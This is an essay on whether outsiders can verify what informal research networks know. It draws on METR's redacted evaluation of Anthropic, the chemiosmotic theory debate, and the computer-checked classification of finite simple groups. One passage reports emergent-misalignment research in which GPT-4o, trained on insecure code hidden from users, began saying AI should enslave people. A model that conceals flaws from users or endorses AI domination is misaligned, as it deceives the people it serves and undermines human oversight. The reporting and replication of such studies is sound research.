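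Anthropic's dealings with METR, the nonprofit that tests AI companies' models, show that a company can give outside researchers broad access to its work without making all of it public. In October 2026 the company announced that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

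METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It interviewed staff and saw figures on model training and computing power, forecasts for a future model, and the test scores of internal models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could speed up its competitors' work.

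Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the parts missing from the report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report or the missing information.

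METR's staff now know a good deal about Anthropic's research that they may not pass on. A survey or co-authorship map would probably show METR as a broker between Anthropic and the rest of the field, and so would overstate how much the rest of the field learns. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and in such cases it would help to have more colleagues examine it. Most of this information is about how fast AI is improving, so the episode doesn't show that Anthropic is equally secretive about methods for making models do what people intend.

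There is also good evidence that company researchers still work with outsiders. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and led 42 of them. On the other 65 or so, they worked with people elsewhere, who saw the results before publication. OpenAI staff appear on 74 papers and Anthropic staff on 51. These papers had presumably passed whatever review the companies require, so they show cooperation on subjects the companies were willing to make public.

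Knowledge can also pass between companies through shared evaluators. Anthropic works with the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and has signed an accord in which AI companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators. An evaluator who tests several companies' models can use what they learn from one to test the next without revealing any secrets.

Staff who change employers probably carry the most know-how, because a legal team can't check what they have learned on the job the way it can check a paper. But Transformer reports that access to a company's best models varies among its employees, some of whom say they have little more access than academics do.

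The survey could measure the effect of secrecy by asking what each exchange was about. Training methods are worth a lot to competitors, while theories about what alignment means mostly are not. If secrecy limits sharing, company staff should share unfinished work on training with outsiders much less often than unfinished theory, and the difference should be smaller or absent among academics. If the difference were the same in both groups, the subject of the work would explain it better than the employer.

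### Research that AI models do

Price and Crane assumed that people do the research and carry the know-how. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's September 2026 estimate of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude now leads. "Leads" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the figure is for August, up from under 1% in February, and is based on about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records, which Claude examined and graded. The estimate covers all of one company's AI research, not just alignment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also tracks how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing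 power, but none of its three measurements shows how delegation affects informal exchange between researchers. People who can ask a model why an experiment failed may have fewer reasons to call a colleague at another institution, and may never learn to diagnose failures themselves. On the other hand, a model's written record of its work might preserve small details that nobody would have thought to mention, like the position of the capacitor in Collins's laser. Researchers could start to study these effects by asking people at several companies which people or tools they consulted the last time they got stuck.

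## Can outsiders check what an informal network knows?

METR's staff saw the evidence on how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but almost everyone else has to take their word for it. People outside an informal network are often in this position, because they never see the drafts or hear the objections. They need some way to tell whether the network is right, because it can be just as confident when it is wrong.

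Price and Crane each studied a research area whose main question has since been settled. Price looked for an invisible college among the biochemists of Information Exchange Group 1. Many of the leading biochemists spent years looking for a compound that did not exist. Crane surveyed mathematicians working on finite groups. The mathematicians were right about their main theorem, but they announced it more than twenty years before they had a complete proof.

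### The compound nobody could find

Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP. They use energy to make ATP by joining a phosphate to a smaller molecule, ADP, and get energy back when they split the two apart. Animal cells make most of their ATP in mitochondria, small bodies with two membranes. In the inner membrane, a series of molecules called the respiratory chain passes electrons along and releases energy from food. By the early 1950s biochemists knew roughly this much, but they didn't know how the energy got from the chain to the ATP.

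They already understood a simpler process, in fermentation, in which an energy-rich compound forms first and then gives up its energy to make ATP. They expected to find a similar compound, a "chemical intermediate", between the respiratory chain and ATP. Mitchell challenged this idea in his 1961 paper, *Coupling of Phosphorylation to Electron and Hydrogen Transfer*, where he called it "the orthodox view".

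The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed 34 biochemists around 1979. Their paper *A possible history of the field* pieces together the search for the intermediate. The 34 were about half of the British and American scientists who had published more than occasionally on the subject, so there were roughly 70 in all. Group 1 had ten times as many members, but 70 is well within Price's limit for an invisible college.

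In the early 1960s several laboratories wrongly announced that they had found the intermediate. In the case interviewees remembered best, a laboratory director told a conference that one of his staff had identified it. The staff member could not repeat the result under supervision, and the director withdrew the claim. Another scientist, a postdoc at the time, said he had stopped believing half of what people in the field published.

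Biochemists checked each other's experiments and caught false claims, but these checks did not test the assumption that an intermediate existed. One interviewee compared the search to going through a haystack "for something without knowing what it is". When a search failed, people could always say the compound was too unstable to isolate.

### Mitchell's theory

Peter Mitchell, a biochemist at Edinburgh, proposed that the intermediate was unnecessary. In his chemiosmotic theory, the respiratory chain moves protons, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, across the membrane. This makes one side more acidic than the other and sets up a voltage between them. The protons release energy as they flow back, and an enzyme in the membrane uses that energy to make ATP. The membrane must form a closed surface, or the protons would leak back.

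If n protons flow back for each molecule of ATP, they supply enough energy only if

n × F × Δp ≥ ΔG,

where Δp is the combined effect of the acidity difference and the voltage, expressed in volts, ΔG is the energy needed to make one mole of ATP in the cell, and F is a constant that converts between the units. Critics as well as supporters could measure Δp and ΔG.

At first the big American laboratories mostly ignored Mitchell's theory. One British biochemist heard about it before the paper came out, as Price would have expected of someone with good contacts, but he heard about it as a joke. A colleague had watched Mitchell point at the needle of a pH meter, couldn't see it move, and concluded that Mitchell was a bit mad. Few biochemists knew the thermodynamics behind the theory, and some had never read Mitchell's earlier papers because they were in microbiology journals. A senior American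 biochemist recalled that when Mitchell spoke in the United States later in the 1960s, all but a few people reacted with "complete disbelief".

It is unclear whether Mitchell belonged to Group 1, but he circulated his work in his own ways. *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Peter Dennis Mitchell FRS* (Hayward, Nardone and Powell, 1997) recounts that he left Edinburgh in 1963 after severe stomach ulcers and restored a large house in Cornwall with £70,000 of his own money. He founded a private research institute there with his colleague Jennifer Moyle. In 1966 and 1968 the institute published his theory in two volumes, known as the "grey books" for their covers. An American biochemist who had spent about three years on a supposed intermediate remembered that Mitchell had sent him "two little books". More than 150 scientists stayed at the house over the next twenty years for private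 discussions.

Mitchell was outside the leading laboratories, but he spread his ideas much as members of an invisible college do, through personal copies and visits. The visits could also change his mind. In 1983 he held a conference for twenty people at the house on whether a particular part of the respiratory chain pumps protons, which he had denied. By 1985 he had accepted that it does.

### How biochemists changed their minds

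In 1966 André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe ran what *An update of the chemiosmotic theory* calls the "acid bath experiment". They soaked chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, in acid, then moved them to an alkaline solution. The sudden difference in acidity across the membrane was enough to make ATP. This was hard to explain without Mitchell's theory, although the experiment used chloroplasts rather than mitochondria.

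Efraim Racker's laboratory took the mitochondrial system apart and rebuilt it from its components, and it still made small amounts of ATP. In 1974 Racker and Walter Stoeckenius put a light-driven proton pump from a bacterium and the ATP-making enzyme from cow hearts into an artificial membrane. The combined system made ATP when they shone light on it. The two proteins came from such different organisms that they were very unlikely to share a special chemical intermediate, but both could work with protons.

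Researchers at the big American laboratories became more receptive to the theory in the early to mid-1970s, but in 1976 Mitchell complained that several eminent authorities still preferred explanations based on unidentified intermediates. He won the Nobel Prize in 1978, 17 years after his paper.

Part of that delay was reasonable, because in 1961 Mitchell had little experimental support and the older theory had helped people analyse the respiratory chain. The resistance after 1966 is harder to defend. Interviewees recalled critics who published refutations based on elementary mistakes in physical chemistry. But Mitchell had won by the time of the interviews, so his supporters may have remembered his opponents as more foolish than they were. Many interviewees told the history as a David and Goliath story, and Gilbert and Mulkay warn that theirs is only one possible version.

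Personal contact probably helped the mistaken theory survive, since many scientists learned what to take seriously from the directors of a few large laboratories. Contact also helped to end the theory, as British postdocs who believed Mitchell took jobs in American laboratories and, according to one interviewee, eventually wore down a leading sceptic.

Mitchell's supporters then made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. He had predicted that n was 2, and for years people used that figure in their calculations. If the energies didn't quite balance, they blamed the measurements. By the late 1970s, experiments suggested that n was 3 or 4.

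### A proof few people could check

In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries in which doing one after another always gives a symmetry in the collection, and each has an opposite that undoes it. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

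Proving that the list of finite simple groups is complete is much harder than finding groups to put on it. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills some 500 articles and, by the highest estimates, 15,000 pages.

In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker describe the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups, a community that looks very much like one of Price's invisible colleges. Its members met at conferences and at year-long programmes in Chicago and Princeton. At a workshop in Germany in 1960, John Thompson lectured on one of the most important steps in the proof long before he published it. In 1972, Daniel Gorenstein presented a plan that divided the remaining work into cases. He then helped assign the cases and kept track of which were finished. His colleagues trusted him to do this, and some called him the godfather of the project.

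The written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depended heavily on the people who had produced it. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, argues that its methods spread mainly through personal contact, and that the articles were partly shorthand for arguments the mathematicians had already settled face to face. She thinks the proof was later in danger of "uninvention", where the articles would survive but nobody would know how to fit them together. Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors, wrote in 2004 that proofs of some "well-known" results had never appeared in print (MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* reproduces part of his article). He and three colleagues later wrote a 350-page overview, which Scientific American (2015) compared to CliffsNotes, the American study guides.

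*Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, by Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, distinguishes between knowing that a theorem is correct and knowing its proof. Most people who used the classification knew only that it was correct, because experts had told them so. The paper also discusses "transferability", a standard proposed by Kenny Easwaran, which a proof meets if a relevant expert can become convinced by considering each step, without trusting whoever wrote it. Hardly anyone could have checked thousands of pages of specialist articles this way, even if every page had been correct.

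### The quasithin gap

One case in Gorenstein's plan concerned quasithin groups, for which a number called e(G) is 2. This is the largest number of independent, commuting elements of the same odd prime order that fit inside any one of certain subgroups connected with the prime number 2.

Geoff Mason announced around 1980 that he had dealt with this case, but he never published the work. He sent out a long manuscript section by section, and only a few people had copies. Mathematicians declared the whole classification complete in 1981. Experts realised only years later that the manuscript was unfinished. Aschbacher wrote a continuation that assumed Mason's results, but Mason's manuscript seemed to lack some of the steps needed to prove them. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page work.

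For years, mathematicians treated an unpublished draft as if it were a proof because experts in the field knew it existed. During that time, they used the classification to solve nearly all the major problems in finite group theory that had been open in 1980. If the quasithin case had contained an unknown simple group, some of those solutions could have been wrong.

The mathematicians' belief was true, but I don't think they had a proof of the quasithin case by 1981, because Aschbacher and Smith still had to supply one.

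### What the computer check found

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the problems they found were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 other departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

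The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) defines unbalanced groups in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Let O(G) be the largest odd-sized normal subgroup of a group G. Mathematicians use normal subgroups to break a group into smaller parts. An involution is an element t, other than the one that does nothing, that has no effect when applied twice. Its centralizer, C(t), is the set of elements that commute with t. The group G is unbalanced if, for at least one involution t, some of O(C(t)) lies outside O(G).

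The theorem identifies which groups are unbalanced, and the proof of the classification relies on it. Axiom found counterexamples to a statement that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on. The theorem was still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

The flaw in the published argument went unrepaired for forty years, so publication alone does not guarantee that anyone will check a result properly. Still, the check mostly vindicated the group theorists. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project's website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books, and none of the errors in them overturned the classification.

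Outsiders no longer have to trust Gorenstein's circle. They can run the code, confirm that it introduces no extra assumptions, and check that the definitions and final statement mean what mathematicians think they mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such claims, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. These checks take some skill, but far less than following 15,000 pages of group theory.

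Nobody is likely to read all 43.1 million lines, so people who want to know why the theorem is true will still need the experts. Axiom needed them too, and Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, a Russian news report, notes that group theorists who knew the original proof took part in the project. The agents also needed a written proof. They could not have found the flaw in the 1986 proof if that proof had existed only in conversations at conferences.

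### Who has checked alignment results?

The biochemists and the mathematicians both had leaders who knew each other well and were confident about the main question. An outsider in 1965 could not have told from this that the mathematicians were on the right track and most of the biochemists were not. Outsiders today likewise can't tell from alignment researchers' close contact and agreement whether they are right or whether they are guilty of groupthink.

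It can be harder to check an alignment claim than to check that a laser works or that a theorem's proof is correct. Some alignment claims depend on experiments with models that only one company can inspect. Others are long arguments about AI systems that nobody has built, and most of these arguments are too loosely worded for a proof checker like Lean.

The most direct evidence on checking is still Navaie's pilot study, in which none of the ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim. Only one met the pilot's standard for transparency. Four of the papers were about reinforcement learning from human feedback, three about safety tests and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), two about interpretability and one about robustness. Only the four papers on safety tests, red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results.

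If none of n papers shows a practice, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Navaie used is

z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

This is why the pilot's upper limit is about 28%. Navaie is working on a larger study of at least 30 papers. If none of 30 cited an independent check, the limit would fall to about 11%.

The interval allows for chance but not for mistakes in judging the papers. Navaie coded them alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed. The larger study will use two coders. A bigger problem is that the pilot recorded only the checks each paper cited. If ten other teams reproduced a result a year later, the original paper would still score zero, as Mitchell's 1961 paper would have.

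Emergent misalignment is probably the best counterexample. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave people. The researchers released their data, and within months other teams, including one at OpenAI, had produced the same effect in other models, sometimes by training them on bad medical advice instead of insecure code.

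Many of the people who reproduced the result were AI safety researchers, so they were outsiders to the project but not to the wider community. They didn't need to know Betley's team, though, because the data were public and the effect appeared in models small enough for a university laboratory to train.

Reward modelling has spread through the chatbot industry, where people well outside the alignment community have confirmed that it can train a model to give answers people prefer. The claim that it makes a model safe is separate and much harder to test.

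Navaie proposes that at least one independent team try to break each major safety claim. Researchers who can't release everything would list what they had withheld and why, explain how a reviewer could get access, and say when they would reconsider. These steps would help outsiders check research on private company models, but not claims that nobody has stated clearly enough to test.

### Can an outsider restate the claim?

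Giving the community's claims to outsiders would be a direct way to find out how much of its knowledge is public. Organisers could ask about 30 alignment researchers, from different employers and subfields, to name five claims each that they consider established. The researchers would answer separately, and the organisers would keep every claim that several of them named. Finding hardly any such claims would already suggest that little in the field is settled.

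The outsiders should be competent machine learning researchers who have never trained with the community, taken its funders' money or written papers with its members. Each would get one claim and a week to read anything public about it, including forum posts, but could not contact the people who made it. They would then write the claim in their own words, say what result would disprove it, and describe a test they could run with public models and data. If the test was cheap enough, they would run it. Forty claims would take 40 weeks, less than a year of one researcher's time.

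Insiders would then judge whether each restatement was accurate, without knowing who had written it. Some restatements should come from other insiders, because people can use the same name for different ideas. The biochemists Gilbert and Mulkay studied described the chemiosmotic theory so differently that it was unclear whether those who accepted it all accepted the same theory. If alignment researchers rejected each other's restatements about as often as the outsiders', they would share little more than the wording of the supposedly established claim.

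AI agents could run many of the tests more cheaply, but they would be less suited to writing the restatements, because a model trained on years of alignment posts isn't much of an outsider.

The main result would be the share of claims that outsiders could both restate accurately and test. With 40 claims, this would be a rough estimate. If ten passed, the 95% interval would run from about 14% to 40%. The organisers should also count how many of the tested claims were true, since a clear, testable claim can still be wrong.

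This method would probably have exposed the quasithin gap in the 1980s. An outsider could easily have stated the classification theorem, but would have found no published proof of the quasithin case. The method would also have raised doubts about the chemical intermediate theory. An outsider in 1965 could have restated the theory without much trouble, but would have struggled to name an experimental result that its supporters would accept as disproving it.

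The reasons for failure would matter as much as the total. If insiders accepted each other's restatements but not the outsiders', the community would probably know something that it hadn't managed to write down. Longer visits or better explanations might help. If outsiders understood a claim but couldn't test it without a company's private model, better explanations wouldn't help, and someone independent would need access to the model.
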